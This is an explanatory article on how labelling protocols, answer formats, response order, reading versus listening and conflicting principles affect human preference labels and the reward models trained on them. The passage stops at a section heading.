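# Does guided feedback collection change the preferences a reward model learns?

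## What is guided feedback collection, and how do labels become a reward model?

Developers of AI assistants train them partly on human judgements of quality. A person, called a labeller, reads a prompt and two responses from a language model, then records which response is better or that they tie. This record is a preference label. The developer uses many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores each response. The developer then uses the scores to train the assistant or to choose among its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it suits goals that are hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, for example, but most people can pick the better of two attempts.

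The collection protocol covers what labellers see on the screen, what question they answer, what they read beforehand and whom they can ask for help. Guidance is any part of the protocol that tells or shows labellers how to judge. Labs have good reasons to guide labellers, since an unguided judgement may be hasty or may rest on a standard the lab never intended. But guidance that influences every labeller also influences the dataset, and nothing in the data separates its effect from the labellers' own preferences. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens or how much it matters, but the mechanics are simple enough to work through by hand.

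### From a click to a score

Suppose a user asks how to remove a screw with a worn-out head. Response A gives one method in three sentences, and Response B lists eight methods under headings. If a labeller prefers A, the dataset stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the labeller's reasons, and usually not the strength of the preference. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic let workers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, then discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

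OpenAI's InstructGPT project is the standard public example of how labels become a reward model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. OpenAI built the reward model from a language model by removing its last layer, so that it output a single number instead of a prediction of the next word, and trained it on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

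What connects the number to the click is the Bradley–Terry model. It is a preference model, meaning an assumption about how people turn what they value into a choice between two options:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 0.85 gives A a 70% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by lowering this loss, averaged over all pairs:

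loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If A and B have equal rewards, the loss on a label for A is 0.69. Once A's reward is 0.85 higher, that loss falls to 0.36, while a label for B would have a loss of 1.20, so a surprising label changes the rewards more than an expected one. If 100 labellers judge the pair and 70 choose A, each vote for A widens the gap in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), and each vote for B narrows it in proportion to σ(gap). The two effects balance when σ(gap) equals 0.70, at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The reward difference is therefore the vote share expressed as log-odds. Real datasets rarely have 100 votes on one pair, so a reward model pools across similar pairs, such as all those comparing a short answer with a long list, and learns tendencies that are common across the labels.

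In practice, scores roughly follow this formula. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* compared the gaps between scores with how often workers chose the higher-scoring response. The formula fit very well for a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels. For one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, workers chose the higher-scoring response slightly more often than the formula predicted.

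The predicted probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that even adding a different constant for each prompt leaves the loss unchanged. OpenAI therefore had to set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the example answers labellers had written averaged 0. Guidance affects the learned reward only where it favours one response over another. If strict instructions make labellers think less of every response by the same amount, their comparisons stay the same. This isn't true for labs that collect ratings, say from 1 to 5, and train a model to reproduce them, because a general change in the ratings for a prompt then alters the loss.

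OpenAI then used the reward model to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. A developer can also leave the assistant unchanged and use best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, the click on A slightly influences what later users read, and optimising hard for the score can magnify a small bias in it.

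### Four kinds of guidance

A labelling interface can guide labellers even without instructions. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), labellers see the query and two candidate responses alongside retrieved reference notes and an analysis of what the searcher wanted. The model being trained writes that analysis. Labellers must score each response separately, on criteria including factual grounding, safety and format, before they compare the two. The design is meant to base judgements more on accurate information than on intuition, but it also shows labellers the model's interpretation of the query before they have settled on their own.

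Written instructions are the most familiar kind of guidance. OpenAI's labellers worked from definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless behaviour, and from rules for trading these off. *Training language models to follow instructions* reports that labellers had to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a request was for something dangerous, a labeller comparing the same two responses could prefer one under the first rule and the other under the second.

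Worked examples with practice go further, since labellers have to show that they have learned the standard. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used 16 annotators to compare long AI-written research reports. Before starting, each had to agree with at least 80% of a set of gold labels, which are answers fixed in advance as correct, and then pass a debrief with the lead annotator. Requiring a pass mark teaches annotators the standard and excludes those who continue to disagree with it.

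In live facilitation, a facilitator explains, answers questions or leads discussion while labelling is under way. OpenAI ran an onboarding process and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a worker under the pseudonym Katya at Mercor, a company that sells training data. One offer to assess chatbot conversations included a video onboarding session 45 minutes after she signed the contract. An answer in a chat room can settle a hard case for everyone who reads it without ever appearing in the written instructions.

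Most projects mix these and change the mixture as they go. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a typical contract in which the buyer and vendor agree on long documents full of corner cases, the labels arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the first weeks are used for calibration. OpenAI also rewrote its instructions during the project. One dataset can therefore contain labels collected under several versions of a protocol.

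### Why an "unguided" protocol is still a protocol

Collecting feedback always involves some guidance, so a lab can't remove it all to reveal what people really prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, comes about as close to unguided collection as a working study can. Its participants saw two responses side by side and picked the one they would prefer to receive. The instructions stressed overall preference and avoided presenting more personal answers as better.

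The researchers still had to make several choices. They asked which answer participants would like to receive, and asking which answer was more accurate might have produced different winners. They offered five options, with "about the same" in the middle. They also set rules for discarding careless work, which removed 151 of 972 judgements. Other teams make different choices on each point. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale with no midpoint. The research-report study did not allow ties, and it deliberately let annotators decide how much each quality should count. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that the number of points and the option of a tie both change the data, but that researchers have not studied the effects of small interface changes much.

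*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats feedback as a measurement that depends on the state of the person, including what they know and how tired they are, and on the state of the interface and the model. This is a conceptual framework that the paper does not test experimentally, but it probably applies to every label. An experiment on guidance therefore compares one protocol with another, even when the researchers call one arm "no guidance". Whether people hold a stable preference before anyone asks is a separate and harder question.

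### What guidance can change

Guidance can change what labellers notice. If it tells them to check the links in a response, for example, they may find broken ones that they would have missed by skimming. It can also change the criterion they apply, as when OpenAI revised its instructions to put truthfulness above helpfulness. Finally, it can change how they record their judgements. A labeller who finds two responses equally good can report a tie if the interface allows it, but must otherwise state a preference they don't have.

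Workers can be given a criterion and still not notice when a response fails it. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were honest as well as helpful. The workers still often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Nobody expected them to do much fact-checking, so they did not notice.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives this a compact form. The log-odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the share choosing A over the share choosing B, which is the same scale as the reward difference) are

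log-odds = η + β × Δ

Δ is how much better A is than the other response under the intended criterion, once a labeller has taken in everything relevant. β is attention, and when it is zero the label carries no information about Δ. η covers defaults, such as a pull towards whichever response comes first or has the more familiar format. Instructions about what counts as good affect whether labellers apply the intended criterion at all, a checklist may raise β, and the layout of the answer buttons mostly affects η. These correspondences are approximate because Xing also includes salience in η, although salience concerns what labellers notice and so relates to attention too.

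The formula is useful because Xing uses it to prove that choice probabilities alone cannot separate its terms. For any proposed set of rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. A vote near 50–50 may therefore mean that two responses are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way few people spotted. Inattention also increases the number of labels needed to tell which response is better. When labellers notice little, halving β quadruples that number.

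### Random error and label shift

Labellers misread, get tired and click the wrong button. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. Over 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response only 68% of the time. An error rate of 20% would produce that figure if each participant held a fixed preference and erred independently in each session (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), though some may have changed their minds.

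Random error shrinks the reward difference between two responses, but it doesn't change which one has the higher reward as long as fewer than half the labels flip. In the screw example, 70% of labellers prefer A. If 10% of all labels flip at random, A keeps 0.70 × 0.90 of the labels and gains 0.30 × 0.10, which makes 66%. The reward difference falls from 0.85 to 0.66 (the match with 66% is a coincidence), and A still has the higher reward.

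A label shift is a change, caused by the protocol, in the share of labellers who prefer a response. Suppose the instructions describe thoroughness as a virtue, which moves the log-odds by 1.2 towards the long list. Now only 41% of labellers choose A, so the reward difference is negative, and an assistant trained on this reward will learn to write lists.

| What happens to the labels | Share choosing A | r(A) − r(B) |
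|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% flip at random | 66% | 0.66 |
| 30% flip at random | 58% | 0.32 |
| Shared shift of 1.2 towards B | 41% | −0.35 |

The shift is not necessarily a mistake. If the lab wanted thorough answers, 41% is closer to its goal than 70% was. But if the shift is a mistake, the usual remedies don't correct it. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 cuts the random error in the estimated share from about nine points either way to about one, but the estimate still centers on the wrong 41%. The reward model may also still fit the labels well. Xing shows that a consistent default, such as a liking for concise answers or a familiar format, fits the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly and becomes part of the reward.

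Agreement between labellers, the most common measure of quality, can even increase when guidance reverses the majority's preference. Two people drawn at random from a group that splits 70–30 between two responses agree 58% of the time. If guidance shifts the split to 10–90, they agree 82% of the time, regardless of which response is better.

Random error preserves the order of the rewards when it is even across comparisons, but uneven error can change it. Xing constructs a case with three responses, truly ranked A, B, C, where attention varies from pair to pair, so that 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. The majority is right in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A because B's easily seen advantage over C gives it such a large win. Guidance that sharpens attention in only some comparisons could therefore reorder the rewards without changing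 anyone's underlying preferences.

### How far labs still use human labels

Many teams now have a language model do the labelling. The practice became popular with *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but had a model choose which of two responses was less harmful according to a written principle. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

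Human labels are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, alongside training data generated by other models. Outsiders don't know in what proportion the leading labs combine the two. Spending on human judgement is rising fast. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. Not all of that money buys preference labels. The 凤凰网 feature describes AI companies paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work, because chatbots trained on ratings had become better at sounding clever than at being reliable.

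Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI labels is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. This is a fair description of people who label independently, because their errors are random. But when labellers all work from the same screen, instructions and chat room, they can make the same errors, as AI models do.

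## Does the answer format or medium change which response people prefer?

Labellers may score responses one at a time or choose between two, with or without the option of a tie, and they may read the responses or hear them. These design choices don't specify what makes a response good, so they are about the mildest guidance a lab can give. If they reversed people's preferences, it would be hard to treat a preference label as evidence about the responses.

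Experiments show that the format strongly affects how often people record a tie and how large a preference they report. The evidence that it changes which response they prefer is much weaker, mostly because people often disagree even when the format stays the same.

### Ratings against direct comparisons

A lab can turn ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether these winners match the ones people pick when they compare responses directly. The researchers used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated the responses individually from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs. Both groups had the same guidelines on accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.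 Four workers judged each response or pair, and the researchers combined the answers of three.

The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an AI model that did the same tasks, but its tables show the two figures the other way round.) This sounds as if most preferences depend on the format. The breakdown is less dramatic:

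| Result for the pair | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in ratings, winner in comparison | 27.5% |
| Winner in ratings, tie in comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Cases where only one format produced a tie account for 45 of the 59 points of disagreement. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response about two-thirds of the time.

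Ratings produce more ties, as one would expect when workers score most responses above 4 and give many of them the maximum of 7. Two responses that both get a 7 are tied even if one is better. The comparison screen also discouraged ties with the words "Use Sparingly" on its tie button, while the rating screen had no such warning. Some of the apparent difference between rating and comparing may therefore come from that warning.

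A bigger problem is that different people used the two formats, so the 59.4% includes ordinary disagreement between people. The paper's data allow an estimate of how much. For the comparison format, the researchers checked how well a fourth worker's answer matched the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side recorded a tie, and the score was 62.7%. Scoring the two formats against each other by the same rule gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%, so the raters matched the comparers about as well as one more comparer did. Random answers with a similar share of ties would have scored about 55%, so neither kind of agreement was high. A panel of three is more consistent than one person, so a second panel of comparers would probably have scored above 63%. The format therefore probably explains some of the disagreement, but far less than the 59.4% suggests.

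In a third format, Bansal and colleagues showed people both responses together and asked them to score each one. The winner differed from the one chosen by separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, even though both formats used the same seven-point scale. The researchers think people attend to different qualities when they can see the alternative. But any two rounds of collection on these responses might differ about this often.

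Some workers' explanations of their answers suggest how a real format effect could arise. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on length and on how to use two characters' names. Both responses broke the rules. Two of the three comparers picked the second response, one of them because it "manages to make a riddle out of it". The raters gave that response 2 out of 7 for ignoring the instructions, and gave the first, duller response a 4. This makes sense, because a person looking at a single response has little to judge it against except the instruction. But this is one example, and the paper's abstract describes an opposite case, in which raters rewarded dense writing and comparers cared about accuracy.

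### What people do when they can't record a tie

If ties cause most of the trouble, a lab might remove the option to choose one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Nvidia dataset that was collected this way. Annotators rated two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then had to say which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not call them equal. The researchers wanted annotators to commit to a choice and look harder at small differences.

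Requiring annotators to pick a winner revealed some preferences that the five-point scale had missed. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% had a consistent winner. But a forced choice can also turn one person's tie into a disagreement between people. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each pair, and 22% of the averages rounded to zero because annotators had chosen different winners. They left those pairs out of training, along with the 10% of tasks in which annotators' answers were too far apart.

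In this dataset, the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90, a far closer match than Bansal and colleagues found. But here the same people gave both answers, one straight after the other, and may have wanted to be consistent. The 0.90 therefore probably overstates how well the formats agree, just as the 40.6% understates it.

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and published in 2026) compares six interfaces and shows how people answer when they can't give a tie. Its 360 participants judged either summaries of news articles or the colours of photographs, with 30 people on each interface for each task. One interface had a slider for a single option, another offered a choice between two options, and a third had a slider for each of several options. The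 other three asked for a ranking. The first of these didn't allow ties, the second did, and the third allowed ties and labelled the positions on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent". Every interface let participants answer "I don't know".

After each answer, a program called a Bayesian optimiser updated its estimate of what the participant liked and proposed new versions. The optimiser plays a similar role to a reward model, but it learns from one person at a time and doesn't use a language model.

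According to the paper's statistical model, participants who had to rank summaries without ties answered "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could record a tie, apparently because they had no preference. For photographs, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Among rankings that allowed ties, people recorded at least twice as many when the positions were labelled. People continued for more rounds with the single slider than with the choice between two options.

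In the summary task, people spent about as long on each option whether they chose between two or ranked several, and they went through a similar number of rounds. On most of the usual measures, the finished summaries also overlapped about equally with a summary written by a person, but this is weak evidence because the scores did not improve over the rounds. Ou and colleagues conclude that the labelled ranking led to results people valued more. Their statistics support this for photographs but show no significant difference between the three rankings for summaries.

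This study has two limitations. The researchers kept 360 of the 635 people they recruited, partly by removing those who answered too quickly, and this could have removed different kinds of people from different interfaces. Participants also steered the program towards their own summaries, so nobody can check whether two groups would have preferred different summaries from the same set. The study shows that an interface changes what people record, but it leaves open whether their preferences change too.

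Whether people can record a tie matters because all three teams discarded ties before fitting a model to comparisons. Suppose 100 labellers judge a pair, 30 choose A, 10 choose B and 60 record a tie. Without the ties, A has 75% of the votes and its Bradley–Terry reward is 1.10 higher than B's. If the lab removes the tie button and the 60 split evenly, A has 60% and the difference falls to 0.41. If 45 of the 60 choose B for a small reason, such as its livelier tone, A has only 45% and the difference is −0.20. The reward model now scores B higher, although nobody with a clear preference has changed their mind. The most plausible way for an answer format to cause a label shift is by making people without a preference pick a side, which they may not do at random.

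### Does the difference reach the reward model?

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the roughly 25,000 ratings and 46,500 comparisons, because human labels cost too much at that scale. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the chosen responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some judges compared the two responses directly and others rated them separately. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

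| Labels used for training | People compared | People rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Comparisons | +11.2 | +4.3 |

The researchers conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format. With human judges, this is clear only for comparisons. The model trained on comparisons led by almost six points when people compared responses. When people rated responses, the model trained on ratings led by 0.7 points, which is too small a difference to mean anything with 553 instructions.

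The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo did the judging and the researchers built the reward models from a different language model. The rating-trained model then won 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings and lost 43.9% to 47.3% under comparisons. Ratings and comparisons normally need different loss functions, so the researchers checked whether that difference caused the pattern by converting the ratings to winners and training both models with the same loss. Each model was still ahead under its own format. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was now judging models trained on its own labels, so any bias it had in one format would affect both the training and the evaluation.

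A lab that collects comparisons and then tests its model with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement. The experiment can't show whether differences between people's ratings and their comparisons affect what a reward model learns, because training used no human labels.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings and human comparisons of the same responses to the same prompts, using Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs in which one response counts as correct. The best model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best one trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. They conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels.

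For comparisons, that information includes the strength of the preference. A reward model trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores strength, scored 91.5. Multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the annotators thought the winner was, gave the 92.7. Another method, which requires a larger reward difference for stronger preferences, did no better than ignoring strength. So a strength scale can help, depending on how the lab uses it.

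This is the best evidence that the choice between ratings and comparisons has little effect on a reward model's overall accuracy. But the models could still prefer different responses, since two models that each get about 7% of pairs wrong could disagree on as many as 14%. The comparison data also left out pairs with no agreed winner, where format is most likely to have an effect. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7, higher than models trained on either alone, so the two kinds of labels did not contain quite the same information.

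### Reading a response or hearing it

Voice assistants raise a similar question, because developers often reuse preference labels for written responses to train speech systems. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested whether those labels also hold for speech. They took 100 prompts, with two responses to each, from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and 21 language models. They randomly assigned participants to read the responses or hear them in a synthetic voice. Because the words were identical, this is the best-controlled experiment on format so far.

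After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and about nine people in each group judged each response. Everyone saw or heard the two responses one after the other, gave each a score from 1 to 100 on a slider without numbers, and then chose a winner or a tie. Listeners had to play each response to the end at least once. The researchers counted the response with the higher average score as the winner.

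Readers and listeners preferred the same response for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. In one reversal, a user asked for an interesting fact about fishes. Readers preferred a response with three facts, by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred one with a single fact, by 91 to 58. In another, a film recommendation ended with dialogue that the model had made up. Readers hardly minded, but listeners gave it 34 points against 75 for the other response. Unlike readers, listeners can't skip unwanted material at the end of a response. However, both examples were among the three largest disagreements in the 100 prompts, so chance probably exaggerated the differences.

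The medium also changed how people used the scale. When readers chose a winner, they scored it 42 points higher on average, compared with 28 points for listeners. A lab that treats every gap under 30 points as a tie will therefore discard many real preferences from listeners. Part of the difference between listeners and readers may be due to a flat voice. In a follow-up on 30 prompts, a more expressive voice brought listeners closer to readers, although the change was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Listeners also scored responses about seven points higher than the people who had held the original conversations did, while readers scored them about the same. A general rise like this matters only for a reward model trained on ratings.

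### How much of the 53% is ordinary disagreement?

Readers and listeners would sometimes disagree even if the medium made no difference, because each panel had only about nine people. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than from who judged them. It was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in audio for a single rater, and 0.74 and 0.81 for the average of about nine raters. The differences between text and audio were not significant. By the usual standards, a lab needs three or four raters for moderate reliability and about nine for good reliability.

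The reliability figures of 0.74 or more describe scores across all 200 responses, so they don't measure how often two panels would pick the same winner. Picking a winner depends on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, which is often small, and some prompts get good responses from every model. A single reader matched the full panel's winner on only 61% of prompts, even though that reader's own scores counted towards the panel's result.

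The researchers also split panels in half at random and checked how often both halves preferred the same response. On 30 of the prompts, the halves agreed 54% of the time for text and 56% for audio. Full panels would agree more often, since a half-panel has only four or five people. If score differences follow a bell curve, these rates correspond to correlations between the halves of about 0.13 for text and 0.20 for audio. Doubling the number of raters raises the correlations to about 0.24 and 0.33. A full text panel and a full audio panel would then agree on about 59% of prompts even if the medium had no effect.

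The observed agreement was 53%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so ordinary disagreement between raters could explain nearly all of the mismatch. This estimate is rough and may overstate the role of ordinary disagreement, because raters were less reliable on those 30 prompts than on the full set. Across all 100 prompts, two panels of readers might agree more than 59% of the time, in which case more of the mismatch could be due to the medium.

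Other evidence suggests that the medium has some effect. The difference between readers' and listeners' preferences varied from prompt to prompt by more than rater noise would produce (p < 0.001). Preferences were stronger in text for some prompts and in audio for others, with no overall shift in one direction.

They also separated the 40 prompts that make sense only after the previous turn of the conversation. On these, the winner flipped between media 68% of the time, compared with 35% for prompts that stand alone. Noise can pull agreement down towards 50% but not below it, so 32% agreement suggests that some preferences reversed. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. But the researchers divided the prompts in several ways, so this result needs to be repeated on new prompts. For now, it is reasonable to think that hearing a response changes how strongly people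 prefer it on some prompts, but the 53% doesn't show that listeners usually want something different.

### Which response comes second, and which is longer

Broukhim and colleagues alternated which response came first, so they could measure the effect of order. The second response scored 2.6 points higher on average, and the advantage was about the same for readers and listeners. A likely reason is that both groups received the responses one at a time, so the second was fresher in their minds when they gave their scores.

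The effect may disappear when people see both responses together. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a study of how people read during labelling, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) showed 300 participants pairs of responses side by side in random order. The participants judged 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people judging each pair, and showed no preference for either side (p = 0.59). The two studies also differ in other ways. For example, the second blurred the text until participants moved the mouse over it. So the contrast fits the idea that showing responses in sequence causes the effect, but does not prove it.

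In the Nvidia dataset, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have favoured what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness ratings favoured the second response by almost the same margin, 39.3% to 33.9%, so asking for a direct choice did not cause the difference. We can't distinguish between the two explanations without knowing how the responses were ordered.

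Randomising the order helps because, although people still favour the second response, the advantage is spread evenly and works like random error. If a lab always shows its newest model second, the same habit shifts the labels in that model's favour.

Response order also affects AI labellers. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, a 2025 paper on training with AI feedback, AI labellers agreed with human choices 63.0% of the time when the response the human preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), swapping the order of two business models changed the answers of all three AI models tested to some extent. To address this, Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its answer changed. This removes the effect of order for each pair but produces more ties.

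The medium may also affect how much people reward length. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, both readers and listeners gave longer responses higher scores, but the same increase in length raised scores by 4.9 points among readers and only 3.5 among listeners. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). People don't always favor longer responses. In the comparisons Bansal and colleagues collected, preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, perhaps because the researchers had capped the length, leaving little padding to reward.

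The way people read may explain the weaker effect in audio. When de Langis and colleagues tracked which words participants uncovered, they found that participants skipped more towards the end of a response, especially one they went on to reject. Readers can see that a response is long and detailed without reading all of it, so length can count in its favour without taking much of their time, while listeners have to spend time on every extra sentence.

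## Do instructions, worked examples and suggested answers change labels?

Labellers given only an answer format must decide for themselves what makes a response good. Designers can explain the criteria in instructions, illustrate them with worked examples, or make part of the judgment for labellers by suggesting an answer. Experiments show that examples and suggestions change what people record, sometimes by a lot, but the participants were writing test questions or tagging interviews, not comparing AI responses. The best-controlled work on telling people what their answers are for used a bargaining game. Studies of people comparing AI responses mostly examine how they handle conflicting criteria.

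### When the criteria conflict

Suppose a user asks for a letter demanding their rental deposit back from their landlord. Response A is a firm letter, ready to send, but it wrongly says the law gives the landlord 14 days to pay. Response B is only an outline, but it correctly explains that the deadline depends on where the user lives. A labeller who puts helpfulness first will probably choose A, and one who puts truthfulness first should choose B.

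OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers followed the first rule when labelling training data and the second in the final evaluations, so they could correctly prefer A in training and B in the evaluations. The assistant would then lose marks for something its training had rewarded.

Anthropic gave its early workers much less direction. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it largely let them "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. Anthropic hoped that varied judgements from many people would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Its advice that "lying isn't helpful" makes honesty part of helpfulness, which is a different way to avoid ranking the two. By that definition, workers should prefer B, because a letter with a false deadline could embarrass the user.

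Anthropic later had a model apply written principles, and didn't rank those either. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model drew one principle each time it compared two responses. If one principle favours response A and another favours response B, the label depends on which principle the model draws. Over many comparisons, each principle counts in proportion to how often it is drawn.

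More recent instructions can vary with the prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a mix of human and AI labels, describes each comparison by its task category, how objective and controversial it is, and which attributes a good response should have. Such a scheme could prioritize accuracy for a legal letter and charm for a birthday poem. This avoids applying a single ranking of qualities to every prompt, but someone still has to decide which qualities matter for each one.

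Even a clear ranking of criteria affects the labels only if labellers can tell which response is better on the top criterion. Suppose 90 out of 100 labellers would choose A if they noticed nothing wrong with it. If helpfulness comes first, those 90 choose A even if they spot the false deadline, but if truthfulness comes first, everyone who spots it chooses B.

| Rule | Labellers who spot the false deadline | Share choosing A | r(A) − r(B) |
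|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness first | Any number | 90% | 2.20 |
| Truthfulness first | 40 of 100 | 54% | 0.16 |
| Truthfulness first | 80 of 100 | 18% | −1.52 |

In the middle row, every labeller follows the instructions, and the reward model still scores the false letter higher. A lab that wants to put truthfulness first therefore has to give labellers the time and means to check facts. Otherwise, changing its written standard may not change much of its data.

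### How much room broad principles leave

Buyl and colleagues call this freedom to decide "discretion", a term from legal theory for the choice a judge has when the law doesn't settle a case. They measured it in two public datasets of human preference labels, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so they took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from an earlier project. For each pair of responses, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which response followed each principle better, or whether neither did.

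The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the others, either every principle that applied favoured the same response, or no principle favoured one. When the principles agreed, human annotators still preferred the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and between 14% and 20% of the time in the Peking University data, depending on whether the label recorded overall preference, helpfulness or safety.

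The researchers call these labels arbitrary, which seems too strong. The labellers never saw the 21 principles, and may have had good reasons that the list leaves out. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. When asked for its overall preferences, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but only because the consensus consisted of its own judgements.

Ordinary error could account for much of the rest. The repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are consistent with an error rate of about 20%. People who agreed with every principle but made errors at that rate would still contradict the principles in about a fifth of these pairs. The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on Anthropic's labels contradicted the consensus about 22% of the time, less often than the labels did, as expected if training averages out some of the random error.

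When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, people most often prioritized rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, which makes sense in a dataset about avoiding harm. No principle took priority in every conflict, so people were weighing them case by case.

The reward models learned much of this unwritten order. The researchers compared orders by measuring the percentage of principle pairs that two orders ranked in opposite ways. This is 0% for identical orders, 100% for fully reversed orders, and should be about 50% for unrelated ones. The two reward models trained on Anthropic's labels differed from the human order by 14% and 21%. A lab that doesn't write down a ranking can therefore end up with one set by whoever did the labelling.

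The order did not carry over to the language models that the researchers then trained with these reward models. Their orders differed from the human order by 71% and 44%, slightly more than before the training. But the researchers measured this by asking the language models to choose between two responses, whereas reinforcement learning changes what a model writes. A model could follow the labellers' priorities in its own writing without applying them when it judges other people's text.

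The Peking University data also includes labels for different questions about the same responses. The order of principles behind the overall preferences differed by 26% from the order behind the helpfulness labels, and by 32% from the order behind the safety labels. The researchers suggest that people asked for a general preference were mostly thinking about helpfulness, but the gap between the two figures is hardly larger than its margin of error, so the evidence for this is weak. It is much clearer that the labels depend on whether people are asked which response is better, more helpful or safer.

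More principles would not remove the need for judgement. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs uncovered but creates more conflicts. Making each principle narrower reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered. Ranking the principles settles conflicts, but labellers still fall back on their own taste when no principle applies.

### Telling people that their choices will train an AI

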